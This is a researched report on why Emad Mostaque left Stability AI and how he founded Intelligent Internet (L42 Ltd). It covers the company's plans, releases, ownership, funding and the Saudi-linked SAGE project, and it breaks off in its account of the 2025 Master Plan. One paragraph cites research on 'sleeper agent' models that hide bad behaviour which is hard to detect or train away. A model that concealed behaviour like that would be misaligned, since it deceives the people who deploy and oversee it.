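# The founding of Intelligent Internet after Emad Mostaque left Stability AI

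## Why did Emad Mostaque leave Stability AI in March 2024?

Emad Mostaque, a British former hedge fund manager, resigned in March 2024 as chief executive of Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He said when he left that he would work on "decentralized" AI. He then started an artificial intelligence company, which he presented first as Schelling AI and, by the end of 2024, as Intelligent Internet.

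Mostaque said he gave up his position of power at Stability AI because too few people hold power over AI. But business reporters wrote that investors had spent months trying to remove him while the company ran short of money.

### Stability AI and its backers

Mostaque founded Stability AI in 2019 with Cyrus Hodes. The company is known for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from typed descriptions. The program grew out of Latent Diffusion, an image generator built by researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and at Heidelberg University, including Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann. The researchers accepted Stability's offer of a supercomputer, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), and the improved program came out as Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

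Stable Diffusion is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other people can adapt to many uses. A model stores what it learns in training as a long list of numbers, called its weights. OpenAI kept the weights of its rival image generator private, but Stable Diffusion's were open, so anyone could download the file of about two gigabytes and run or alter the model on their own machine.

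Training a foundation model takes far more compute, the processing power of specialized chips, than adapting a finished one. Whoever owns the chips therefore has a lot of influence over which models exist. In *Emad Mostaque*, a November 2022 interview by Weights & Biases, Mostaque said Stability's original cluster had four thousand Nvidia A100 chips and called access to it "the spice".

*Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reports that Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque about ten days after the first test release. Within another ten days, he told someone close to him that he had an offer. The venture firm Lightspeed joined as co-lead, and on 19 September 2022 Stability AI closed a $101 million round at a valuation of $1 billion. Weeks before, smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million, and it had been behind on its Amazon cloud bills.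 Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, took a seat on the board.

### What "decentralized" means here

In centralized AI, a few companies control the models, computing power and decisions. Decentralized AI is built, run or governed by many independent parties, with no single owner in control. Open weights alone don't make AI decentralized. Anyone could run Stable Diffusion, but one company, controlled by one man, decided what to train next on its own cluster.

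People often confuse decentralizing AI with making it open. Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*, suspected that Mostaque was really worried about closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. That would be a different complaint, since publishing the models' weights would resolve it. Advocates of decentralization think open models have already proved inadequate, according to Axios' *Decentralizers look to break giants' hold over AI* (2024), partly because the big technology companies have embraced them too.

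Many of these advocates want to build on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A token is a unit on a blockchain that a project can use to pay contributors or count votes. Web3 refers to projects that use blockchains and tokens to coordinate and pay people without a central operator. The Render Network, for example, runs a blockchain marketplace where owners of idle graphics chips sell computing time.

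### The resignation

Stability AI announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and from the board "to pursue decentralized AI". The board named the chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and the chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, as interim co-chief executives and began looking for a permanent chief executive. In his farewell, Mostaque said the company was "in capable hands".

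Sources disagree by a day about when Mostaque resigned, probably because of time zones. Stability's announcement gives the date only as "earlier today", and Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* that it went up late on Friday, 22 March. Axios uses that date, but Mathews and Garfinkle put the resignation on Saturday the 23rd. Mostaque's post on X is stamped 3:37 a.m. on 23 March in the copy in The Renaissance Times' *Stability AI CEO Resigns Over "Centralized AI" Concerns*. If that is London time, it was 11:37 on Friday night in New York.

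Mostaque's post read, "Not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI." He added that he was all in on decentralized AI and promised more soon. By 24 March, SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) had quoted the first line as "you can’t beat centralized AI with more centralized AI", and when The Sequence interviewed him some months later, the interviewer credited him with coining that version. The original has no subject and reads like a remark about his own plans, but the small rewording turns it into a general rule.

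### Mostaque's account

Mostaque gave his reasons in a second post on 23 March. *Emad Mostaque, Stability AI CEO resigns* (Gülen, 2024) reproduces the post, in which he wrote that his shares carried a majority of the vote at Stability and full control of the board, and that "The concentration of power in AI is bad for us all". He had decided to step down to fix this "at Stability & elsewhere". He also called for more transparent and distributed governance of AI, which he described as a hard problem. The Decoder, in *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*, interpreted him as saying that his shares gave him too much power over the company. That is a fair reading, though he did not say so directly.

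If the problem was that one shareholder could outvote everybody else, resigning as chief executive did not solve it, because the votes go with the shares. Transferring the shares to a foundation, for example, would have solved it, but Mostaque announced nothing of that kind when he left.

Soon afterwards, Mostaque gave more detail on the "Moonshots" podcast about what he wanted "elsewhere". Axios reports that he distrusted OpenAI's governance and worried that governments would lock AI down. He favored "a national model for every country, owned by the people of that country".

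### The reported account

The quarrel with investors began long before they put their complaints in writing. A person familiar with the matter told Mathews and Garfinkle that by the end of January 2023, Viswanath was already saying Stability should hire a new chief executive. Investors also asked Mostaque to raise more money. The company met several venture firms during 2023, seeking a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion, but none invested. Mostaque disputes that there were formal talks about a valuation. A former employee partly blamed him for the failure, recalling that the confidential files for prospective investors were always two weeks from being ready. Mostaque replied that existing and strategic investors who asked for access got it.

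In June 2023 Forbes, citing interviews with more than 30 people, accused Mostaque of exaggerating his credentials, his partnerships and his part in Stable Diffusion. The model's original developers said he had misled the public, and PetaPixel notes that Stability's press releases had left out where the program came from. Mostaque denied the allegations in a blog post and said he had worked with some of the organizations in question through an earlier Covid-19 project. He had named the laboratory and the two lead authors unprompted in the November 2022 interview, so the complaint about credit is stronger against the company's publicity than against his own statements. A month after the Forbes article, Hodes sued him, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling a 15% stake for $100. Mostaque disputed that as well.

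Mostaque's break with Coatue and Lightspeed came in October 2023. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October because of a conflict over a new investment by the chipmaker Intel, and Lightspeed's partner gave up his observer role that fall. On 24 October, Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company negotiate a sale. Lightspeed also wrote to the board that month, according to a Forbes investigation published a week after he resigned. The letter said his mismanagement had "severely undermined" Lightspeed's confidence in him and urged the company to find a buyer. Mathews and Garfinkle saw documents in which Lightspeed expressed surprise at how little cash Stability had and complained that recent figures did not match earlier ones.

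*Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) made the Coatue letter public in November and reported that Stability had approached two other AI companies, Cohere and Jasper. A Stability spokesperson said the company was not trying to sell itself and that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental" to its success. Staff kept leaving, and in the week Mostaque resigned, Forbes reported that Rombach, Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, had left.

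Reports on the company's finances give several figures, some monthly and some yearly, and they include both forecasts and actual results. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* gives the figures from the Forbes investigation.

| Period | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Revenue of $1.2 million | Bergen and Metz, from a deleted post by Mostaque |
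| October 2023 | Spending of about $8 million a month | Bergen and Metz, from two people familiar with the matter |
| Full year 2023 | Costs of $153 million, revenue of $11 million | The Decoder, from an October 2023 management forecast that Forbes cited |
| November 2023 | Revenue heading for $3 million | Bergen and Metz, from the same deleted post |
| February 2024 | Revenue of $5.4 million, costs of $8 million | The Decoder, from a forecast that Forbes cited; apparently for one month |

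The annual forecast works out to nearly $13 million a month, well above the $8 million that Bloomberg's sources gave. One possible reason is that Stability was not paying all of its costs. Forbes also reported that the company had left millions of dollars in cloud invoices unpaid.

By any of these figures, the company was losing a lot of money in 2023. But revenue was rising, and if the February forecast held, the monthly gap had shrunk to $2.6 million. This lends some support to Mostaque's statement on Reddit before he left that Stability was ahead of its forecasts and aimed to be cash flow positive within the year. After the Forbes investigation, he pointed out that OpenAI had had seven years and over a billion dollars to build with. He also admitted mistakes in managing the team and said the company had only started to focus on revenue in late 2023.

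It is less clear how close Stability came to running out of money. Forbes reported that it had less than $4 million in cash in October 2023, about two weeks of spending at the rate Bloomberg gave. Prem Akkaraju, who became chief executive in June 2024, said in December 2024 that the company had more than 90 days' worth of cash when Mostaque left. These accounts can both be right, since Intel and the server maker Supermicro each put money in around the end of 2023. Intel put in just under $50 million according to Bloomberg, or $20 million according to Forbes. Even so, 90 days of cash is not much for a company that has just failed to raise a large round.

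### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts barely disagree about who made the decision. Mostaque told Fortune that he held a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism for removing him, and Mathews and Garfinkle agree that Coatue could not unseat him. After the investors left, the board consisted of Mostaque, two of his executives and an early backer, Jim O'Shaughnessy. "Ousted" is therefore too strong. Investors could still make the job very hard to do, though, and a leaked letter of no confidence from a lead backer is a serious obstacle to raising new money.

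His motives are harder to establish, partly because he gave more than one. In an email to Fortune that week, he wrote that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and did not mention the concentration of power. He said he had been thinking about leaving for a month. This account fits the investors' complaint fairly well, but it is also consistent with his having another project he preferred to work on.

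Charles King, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, thought Mostaque was most likely reacting to pressure to sell Stability to a much larger company. That would connect the explanations about money and power, because such a sale would have been a clear case of centralization. According to The Decoder's summary of Forbes, Mostaque did resist a sale, but Bloomberg reported that Stability had itself approached possible buyers under his leadership.

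Mostaque was advocating decentralization more than a year before he resigned, so he did not take up the idea just to give himself a dignified exit. In November 2022, a month after the party for Stability's $101 million funding round, he told Weights & Biases that "no one entity" should control the technology, including Stability. He described a deliberate move to spin off its research communities as independent bodies and make Stability one of many compute providers. In an undated early profile by Mercury, he imagined separate AIs for countries such as India or Kenya, an idea close to the national models he was promoting in 2024. On 18 March 2024, days before he resigned, the graphics software company OTOY (2024) announced that he had joined the Render Network's advisory board.

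The same 2022 interview also contains the best evidence for the other side. He said Stability's first plan had been a Web3 federation of online communities that would reward their members. He dropped it after "a month or so" because he had decided that selling software and services around open models was a better approach. For the next year and a half he ran a conventional venture-backed company in which he held the controlling vote. He later told The Sequence that in scaling Stability he had adopted a corporate structure similar to that of the large AI companies, and had seen the arms race that follows, with its giant funding rounds and pressure on hiring. He already held the belief before Stability's crisis, but he acted on it by leaving only after a funding round had failed and the company had lost its best-known researchers.

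## What was Schelling AI, and how did it become Intelligent Internet?

Mostaque left Stability AI in March 2024, promising to work on decentralized AI and to say more soon. By that summer he was giving interviews as the founder of Schelling AI, whose name comes from game theory.

### Schelling points and Bitcoin

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the idea with two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place or time. When he put the problem to a group of people, most chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. Plenty of other places would work just as well, but each person expects the others to think of Grand Central.

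Mostaque told The Sequence that Bitcoin is sometimes described this way too. Its software pays new coins to whoever first finds a number that solves a puzzle, and any computer can check the answer almost instantly. This has led people around the world to fill warehouses with chips that do nothing else, though no company runs Bitcoin or tells anyone to buy hardware for it. By Mostaque's figures, the network uses 160 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 350 for all the world's data centers. He thought a similar incentive could perhaps supply the compute for open models "owned and governed as widely as possible".

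He also expected billions of robots and trillions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They would need ways to coordinate with each other. For example, an agent is unlikely to have a bank account, so it would need another way to pay. It would also need to verify what other agents send it.

Bitcoin shows that money can attract an enormous amount of specialized hardware with nobody in charge. Its payments work because a computer's answer is trivial to check, but nobody has an equally easy way to test whether a stranger's computer has improved a medical model. Mostaque seems to have recognized this difficulty, since he said no existing blockchain could support AI in health, education or government.

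Mostaque's most direct explanation of the name concerns datasets, not Bitcoin. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI* (2024), a podcast interview released on 25 December, he said he "originally called the company shelling" (the transcript's spelling) because he wanted to build standard, very high-quality datasets and keep improving them. His example was the Pile, a text collection that became a standard after the research group EleutherAI released it. Researchers use such a dataset partly because other researchers do, which makes it a Schelling point of sorts.

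### From "decentralized" to "distributed"

Mostaque's interview with The Sequence is undated but must come from the summer of 2024 or a little later. In it he mentions Google's Gemma 27B, and AI News' *Gemma 2 tops /r/LocalLlama vibe check* (2024) shows that people were already comparing that model with its rivals by 17 July. He also refers to his white paper "How to Think About AI", which he presented on a podcast on 13 August. So within about half a year of resigning to pursue decentralized AI, he told the interviewer that he had "moved away from decentralised AI" and now thought that "distributed AI is where it is at".

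One of his reasons was technical. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of weights. Thousands of chips share the work, and they have to keep exchanging results so that they all adjust the same model. For a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes. Chips in the same data center can send that in seconds, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about three hours, and training takes many thousands of exchanges. Because of this overhead, Mostaque said, decentralized training of full models "will always lag behind centralised clusters".

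"Always" may be too strong, since researchers keep finding ways to exchange less data. With a method called DiLoCo, for example, each site trains for many steps before it shares anything. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Mostaque in December that several papers had shown training could work across a handful of large sites, though perhaps not across everybody's spare laptops. Mostaque found the advances interesting but didn't change his view, saying, "For pretraining, just have a cluster and just train on that cluster."

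He proposed a division of labor instead. A few large players would train base models, as Meta did with Llama, and "swarms" of people, and later agents, would adapt them and improve the data. In December, he put the cost of training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 at roughly $40 million, and of adapting it to Arabic at roughly $100,000 to $200,000. Even if those estimates are well off, far more people can afford to adapt a model than to train one. An adapted model can also be more useful locally. Mostaque thought, for example, that a model for Bulgarian cancer research would do far more for Bulgaria's health system than a general American one.

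Mostaque did not expect the adapted models to be the best in the world. He said closed models would always outperform open ones, because anyone can take an open model and add private data to it. But he thought small models were already good enough for many purposes. The economist Herbert Simon, whom he named as an inspiration for the design of Schelling AI, used the term "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets your needs without looking for the best one.

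Mostaque had also become "somewhat disillusioned" with Web3. He said too many projects pursued "decentralisation for the sake of it" and relied on speculation, when they were supposed to build systems that let people coordinate without trusting each other. He still thought they were good at pooling spare hardware and handling payments, and he saw some value in their experiments with online self-government, which had made "all the mistakes of democracy and more".

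All this gives up much of the March slogan, at least if "beat" means building better models. If the base models come from giant clusters and the closed models stay ahead, centralized AI wins that contest. Mostaque still objected to concentrated power, saying that AI for health, education and government should not be "controlled by an unelected few".

Distribution doesn't necessarily solve that problem, because a model can run on everybody's machines while one company decides whether there will be a next version, as with Stable Diffusion. Labenz raised this in December by asking what would happen if Meta stopped releasing Llama. Mostaque replied that Llama was fine for many purposes but unsuitable for regulated industries such as health care, so somebody had to build fully open models for those. That would reduce the dependence on Meta, but it would require a new central trainer, at first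 his own company. He said he wanted to make the system "distributed and decentralized within a few years", so he had not entirely dropped the older term "decentralized".

### When the name changed

Mostaque was still publicly using the name Schelling AI in late summer 2024. Notes on the 13 August episode of the Moonshots podcast, *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation* (2024), list him as the founder of Schelling AI. In September he spoke at TOKEN2049, a cryptocurrency conference in Singapore. The organizers' summary of the talk, *The Future of Crypto is AI* (2024), ends with an invitation to join the mission at "Shelling AI".

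Labenz introduced Mostaque as the founder of the Intelligent Internet in the Cognitive Revolution interview. He remarked that 2025 was two weeks away, which dates the recording to mid-December 2024. By then Mostaque had published a Substack essay called the "Intelligent Internet Primer", though he said the company hadn't "really pushed it out there". The company therefore probably changed its name publicly between September and mid-December 2024.

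Accounts differ on whether this was one company or two. According to IQ.wiki's biography of Mostaque, he founded Schelling AI and then "also" launched Intelligent Internet. But Mostaque said he "originally called the company" Schelling, which only makes sense if he renamed a single company, and he is in a better position to know. He also described Intelligent Internet in December in nearly the same words he had used for Schelling AI over the summer, when he told The Sequence that in five years it would offer "universal basic intelligence to everyone". He didn't explain in his remark about the name why he dropped the old one, which the conference organizers and the podcast's transcript both misspelled.

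IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet* dates the company's account on X to April 2024, a month after Mostaque left Stability AI. The date is weak evidence that he had chosen the name by then, because an account keeps its creation date when its owner changes the handle.

### The proposal of December 2024

In the primer and the interview, Mostaque said he wanted to give everyone free access to a basic level of AI, which he called "universal basic AI". He was mainly interested in what he called AI "for living", meaning health care, education, government and other regulated fields. People could still pay Anthropic or OpenAI for more capable AI, and he expected Apple and Google to give away personal assistants. But he didn't see anyone building open AI for the regulated fields, and he thought current models were already good enough for that work.

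The system would have three tiers, which Mostaque described mostly by their hardware. His figures referred to the H100, then Nvidia's standard data-center chip.

| Tier | Hardware | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal devices | Phones and laptops, soon with about 16 gigabytes of memory for AI | Run a person's own assistant, offline if necessary |
| Distributed nodes | 128 to 256 H100s in a hospital or bank, for example | Adapt models to the institution and its data |
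| Hypernodes | Thousands of H100s, or the equivalent, for a country | Organize national datasets and provide nearly free AI to the population |

The bottom tier is cheap to run. Mostaque said that a small model needs about five watts on a laptop's AI chip. Labenz worked out that at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one nonstop would cost about 2.4 cents a day, or less than $9 a year, on top of the price of the device.

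Labenz was surprised that the top tier was so small. He pointed out that a country with a few thousand chips would struggle to train a foundation model from scratch. Mostaque answered that only one organization in the world has to do that, and every country can then adapt the result. In the long run, he wanted the people of each country to decide what goes into their own education data, and "some sort of multilateral foundation" to look after the general datasets.

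Mostaque wanted the training data to be public along with the weights. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" had shown that a model can contain hidden bad behavior that is very hard to detect or train away, so a hospital can't tell from the weights alone whether a model is safe. Labenz asked Mostaque whether his hope for safety depended on open data. Mostaque called open data "necessary, but not sufficient", since nobody can yet fully explain how a model gets from its data to its answers.

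Labenz also put the leading laboratories' case to Mostaque. Their chief executives expected to pull far ahead of everyone else, and even the Allen Institute for AI, a well-funded open laboratory, relied on GPT-4 or a similar model to produce examples for the later stages of training. If the leading laboratories did pull ahead, open models might lose this source of training examples. Mostaque answered that most work is more like cooking from a recipe than inventing one. That is a reasonable answer for everyday use, where a reliable assistant that follows medical guidelines would help many people. But it doesn't really address the worry about power, because whoever owns the models that invent the recipes would still have a great deal of it.

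To pay for all this, Mostaque planned to issue a digital coin through what the primer called "proof of beneficial compute". There would be 21 million coins, as with Bitcoin. The company would sell them and spend the money on computers for uses such as cancer research, and holders would vote on where the computing power went. Mostaque told Labenz that holders could not redeem the coins for anything, so their price would depend on other people wanting them, as Bitcoin's does.

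A few months earlier, Mostaque had criticized Web3 projects for relying on speculation. Now he hoped to fund free AI partly from people's desire to hold the coin "for appreciation or for status". He would say the difference is that his buyers' money would pay for public computers rather than make someone rich. That is a real difference, but a fall in demand for the coin would still cut off the funding. He was still working out the details and promised to publish them in the new year.

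### The first releases, March to July 2025

The company released datasets and software before it published any details of the coin. IQ.wiki dates the first release, II-Thought, to 25 March 2025, and HyperAI's *II-Thought-RL-v0 Multi-Task Question Answering Dataset* gives the same month. The dataset contains more than 340,000 problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward when its answer is right. Intelligent Internet's *II-Thought* describes starting with about 2.7 million problems, many from existing public collections, and removing duplicates and unclear questions. The company also removed problems too similar to well-known tests, because a model that has seen the test questions in training can score well from memory.

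This is close to the kind of standard dataset that Mostaque said he named Schelling AI after. But most of it is mathematics and code, and the company acknowledged that the dataset had too few problems in medicine, science, engineering and finance.

To test the data, the company trained a small DeepSeek model on about 53,000 of the problems. The model improved on all ten tests, by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. The company's table lists the new model's average as 44.84, below the original's 45.10, but the new model's ten scores average 47.7. The listed average looks like a copying mistake, because 44.84 is also the new model's score on the last test in the table.

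II-Researcher came out within days. It is a framework for building agents that search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations, much like OpenAI's Deep Research. Ecosyste.ms' *II-Researcher* (2025) dates its code repository to 28 March. Intelligent Internet's announcement, *II-Researcher*, put the concentration of power first among the problems the company was founded to tackle.

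The next release was II-Medical-8B, a model with eight billion weights that answers medical questions. Featherless' *II-Medical-8B* (2025) gives its publication date as 12 May, while IQ.wiki gives 15 May, perhaps because Intelligent Internet uploaded the file a few days before announcing it. Featherless reports a score of 40% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and compares this with the results of much larger OpenAI models. II-Agent, a general assistant that can browse the web and run commands on a computer, followed on 20 May. IQ.wiki reports that it scored about 71% on GAIA, a test for such assistants.

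Both products depended on models from the large companies. II-Medical-8B is an adapted version of Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December Mostaque had praised the Qwen models but complained that nobody had "any idea what's inside" them, and he had argued that health care needs models with open data. The company said its medical models were for research, not clinical use. Intelligent Internet introduced II-Agent on its blog, *The Blog*, by saying that agents need an "open, transparent and auditable foundation". II-Agent's own code was open, but it was built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic that did the reasoning.

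This roughly matches the division of labor Mostaque had described to The Sequence, in which large companies supply the base models and others build on them. It makes sense as a way for a small company to start, but the fully open medical model he had called for in December would have needed a different base.

In July the company released Common Ground, an application for working with teams of AI agents. Intelligent Internet's *Common Ground* emphasizes that users can inspect and redirect the agents' decisions as they work. Intelligent Internet's *Commons Week* lists the release for "Thu 18 Jul", but 18 July 2025 was a Friday. The correct date is almost certainly Thursday the 17th, which Ecosyste.ms' *Common Ground* (2025) gives for the code repository and IQ.wiki gives for the announcement. On 24 July, Mostaque published his "Master Plan" and a whitepaper detailing the coin.

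## Who founded the company, what is its legal form and who has paid for it?

The company that published the whitepaper is a small private business in London with one director. It names only Mostaque as a founder, and as of April 2026 it had not disclosed any investors.

### L42 Ltd

Intelligent Internet is the trading name of L42 Ltd, a private company under the law of England and Wales. Its *L42 LTD. PRIVACY POLICY*, last updated on 13 February 2026, gives the company's field as AI and "crypto-related technologies". IQ.wiki calls L42 the parent company, but both names refer to the same company, so a contract with Intelligent Internet is a contract with L42.

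CorpSignals' *L42 Ltd*, a profile of the company based on its UK filings, dates L42 to 14 April 2024, about three weeks after Mostaque left Stability AI. The company therefore existed while he was using the name Schelling AI, and changing its trading name didn't require a new company. The profile doesn't cover earlier legal names, so "Schelling AI" may once have been the legal name too.

L42 may also have sister companies or subsidiaries. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with "affiliated companies" in its corporate group but doesn't name any. This could be standard legal wording, but if the affiliates exist, they could hold some of the project's staff and money, which L42's own accounts wouldn't cover.

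According to CorpSignals, L42 has one director and one owner with 75% or more, each an individual who lives in the UK, but the profile doesn't name them. OYM Research, a site that rates cryptocurrency projects, identified Mostaque as the sole director in an April 2026 review that cites Companies House, the official register. He is almost certainly the main owner too.

Other people may hold the rest of the shares. A UK company has to report anyone who owns more than 25% of it as a "person with significant control", so an investor or early employee with 10% of L42 would not appear among its reported owners. Their names would normally be in the shareholder details filed with the company's confirmation statement, a yearly check that its public record is up to date. L42's latest statement is from 12 April 2026.

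### The founder and the staff

Mostaque signed the July 2025 Master Plan as "Founder & CEO", and he is the only author named on the whitepaper. IQ.wiki lists no one else on the team and notes that the company's GitHub page shows no other public members.

The only claim that Intelligent Internet had a co-founder comes from an undated Mobilium Global business blog post, *Intelligent Internet founder & the world's leading authority/inventor of AI technology*. Its photo caption describes Zehra Qureishi as a co-founder of Intelligent Internet, but its headline calls her a co-founder of Stability AI. The post is not a careful source, since it credits Mostaque with inventing AI technology, and it may have confused the two companies. Qureishi could still have helped to start Intelligent Internet, because a co-founder doesn't have to be a director or own a large stake.

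The people who do the technical work are easier to find. Hugging Face's *II*, the company's page on a site for sharing models, lists 11 member accounts, including those of Mostaque, Phung Van Duy, Quy Pham, Yizhou Zheng, Ju Huo and Ngo The Anh Khoa. An account called "pvduy", presumably Phung Van Duy's, recently updated the medical models. The page gives no job titles or starting dates, so it doesn't show who was there at the beginning, and some members could be contractors or outside collaborators.

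Estimates of the company's size are fairly close. CorpSignals gives 15 employees, and OYM Research gives about 18, citing the business database PitchBook. OYM Research also reports that six to eight engineers in Vietnam do most of the machine learning work. Simplify's *Intelligent Internet*, a profile on a job site, gives a range of 11 to 50 employees. The profile also gives 2025 as the founding year, which is a year too late for L42 but matches the company's first public releases.

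### Who has paid for it?

In April 2026, OYM Research found no publicly disclosed funding and suggested that Mostaque might be paying for the project himself. Simplify lists the total funding as "N/A", which means the site has no figure, not that nobody has invested.

L42's accounts give some idea of the scale. According to CorpSignals, they run to 30 April 2025 and show current assets of £263,331. Current assets are cash and other things that a company expects to turn into cash within a year. L42 filed as a micro company, a category for businesses that meet at least two of three conditions:

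- turnover below £632,000
- total assets below £316,000
- fewer than ten employees

If L42 had 15 employees, it must have qualified on turnover and assets. CorpSignals warns that its figures may be rounded or inaccurate, but unless they are badly wrong, L42 was not holding a large sum from venture investors in April 2025. It could have raised money earlier and spent it, an affiliate could have held the money, or L42 could have raised money since then. L42's accounts for the following year are due by the end of January 2027.

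L42's current assets would not support its staff for long. If each employee cost £40,000 a year, 15 of them would cost £600,000, more than twice those assets. Somebody was probably putting money in, because sales are unlikely to have made up the difference. The company released its first dataset only five weeks before the accounting period ended, and it gave the dataset away.

Mostaque himself seems the most likely funder. He had worked in hedge funds for 13 years, and OYM Research reports that he invested in the AI startup Prime Intellect in March 2025, so he seems to have had money to spare. He may also have received something for his stake in Stability AI. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd* shows that he stopped being a person with significant control of that company on 28 October 2024, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid him for his shares.

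Mostaque could plausibly have paid for the early work himself. He estimates that adapting a model about nine times the size of II-Medical-8B would cost roughly $200,000 at most. But the company has not published an amount or confirmed that the money was his.

The planned coin had not brought in any money by April 2026, because the company had not issued it. In the introduction to his December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said he intended to buy a few coins because he wanted the project to succeed, not because he expected a profit. OYM Research warned that a token trading under the ticker "II" had no connection to the company.

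Products could eventually bring in revenue, but II-Agent may have cost the company more than it earned. In the October 2025 test version, users could connect their own accounts with model providers and pay those providers directly. Intelligent Internet later announced on its blog that a version on its website included Gemini 3, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Providers normally charge for every request to these models. OYM Research describes II-Agent as free, and if that includes the built-in models, L42's bills would have grown with every new user.

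### SAGE and the FII Institute

The company's most prominent partner is the FII Institute, which holds a large investment conference in Riyadh each year. According to Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open*, Mostaque and Peter Diamandis announced SAGE, the "Sovereign AI Governance Engine", at the ninth conference, FII9, in October 2025. Diamandis hosts the Moonshots podcast and sits on the institute's board.

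SAGE would let governments try out a policy in a simulation before adopting it. On 28 October, FII Institute (2025) promised that the system would model a proposal's social and economic effects and include AI assistants in several languages to help officials use it. Local developers could add their own tools for fields such as health care and transport. Al Majalla's *FII draws up roadmap for responsible investment and AI* adds that SAGE would test a measure against a model of the country that accounts for inequality, vulnerable groups and regional differences. A government could see, for example, which regions would lose money under a new way of funding schools.

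Accurate predictions of how people will respond to a new policy would be very useful, but they are hard to make, and neither the institute's announcement nor the company's included any evidence that SAGE's predictions are accurate. The institute planned to show an early version of SAGE at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 and to launch the full version at its 2026 conference. In late April 2026, OYM Research still described SAGE as announced but not yet shipped.

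It is unclear who built or owns SAGE. Intelligent Internet's *Augmented Intelligence* lists SAGE among the company's own open-source tools and research. But FII Institute's announcement credits unnamed "global AI experts" and doesn't mention Intelligent Internet, Mostaque or Diamandis. Elsewhere, the institute describes SAGE as "Developed in Saudi Arabia", which is surprising for a product of a London company whose engineers reportedly work in Vietnam. Perhaps a separate Saudi team did part of the work, or the institute was claiming credit for a project it had sponsored.

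The FII Institute calls itself a global nonprofit foundation with an investment arm. OYM Research reports that the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, runs the institute. The institute's own announcements also show close ties to the Saudi state. In October 2023, it launched an ocean restoration project with the Saudi Ministry of Energy. The Saudi ambassador to the United States, who was on the institute's board of trustees, announced the project (FII Institute, 2023).

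None of these announcements discloses a payment to Intelligent Internet. The institute said it would "attract capital" to expand SAGE and similar projects, but it didn't give an amount or say who would receive the money. This evidence is not enough to count Saudi Arabia among the company's funders. However, the institute invests in companies, so it could have put money into the project without announcing it.

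OYM Research argued that the connection raises questions about the company's talk of "sovereign" AI. Mostaque had objected to unelected control of AI for government, and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. He could answer that if SAGE is open source, every country can run and change its own copy without Saudi permission. That would address the worry about dependence on a foreign state, but it would not help people whose own government is unelected, since that government would decide which policies to simulate and what to do with the results.

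### What the owner controls and what outsiders can do

In an English company, shareholders with more than half the votes can normally appoint and remove directors. With 75% they can also rewrite the articles, which are the company's internal rules. L42's main owner therefore has nearly complete control, unless the articles give someone else special rights. Mostaque is L42's only director, so nobody on the board can oppose him. At Stability AI, his investors attended board meetings until late 2023.

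An ordinary private company also has no legal duty to keep its work available to the public. Mostaque could have chosen a community interest company, an English form for social enterprises that limits how much of its assets the owners can take out. He could also have given a foundation a controlling stake in L42. CorpSignals still showed one individual with at least 75% after the April 2026 filing, so he had not given a foundation control by then.

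L42 presumably owns most of the code. Under UK law, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. A contractor keeps the copyright unless the contract transfers it, so L42's rights to some of the work could depend on its agreements with the engineers in Vietnam.

According to OYM Research, the company publishes its models and main code under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work without asking permission, as long as they include the license, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they change. The license also covers any patents that contributors hold on their part of the work, and L42 cannot withdraw it from people who follow the terms. L42 could release the next version under stricter terms, but the old one would still be available under the Apache License.

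Outsiders have already used this freedom. A group called DevQuasar, for example, has published compressed versions of the company's models that need less memory. A group that disliked Mostaque's decisions could also develop its own version of II-Agent, but only under another name, because the license doesn't grant rights to L42's trademarks.

OYM Research gave the company 13 points out of 15 for openness but 2 out of 20 for decentralized governance. Those scores are one reviewer's opinion, but the gap is reasonable. If Mostaque closed L42, a hospital that had downloaded II-Medical-8B could keep running it and pay somebody else to improve it. People who used II-Agent through the company's own website would lose the service and have no vote on the decision.

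## How did the 2025 plan propose to pay for the network and share control of it?

On 24 July 2025, Mostaque published a plan to pay for free public AI with a new digital coin and to give up control of the system in stages. He set it out in a short manifesto, *Master Plan (open source, not so secret)*, and a longer technical document, the *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*.

### The Master Plan

The plan has four parts:

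1. Build a "Bitcoin for the Intelligence Age", a currency that people can create only by doing useful work, starting with computing for open AI.
2. Use it to give everyone an AI agent of their own.
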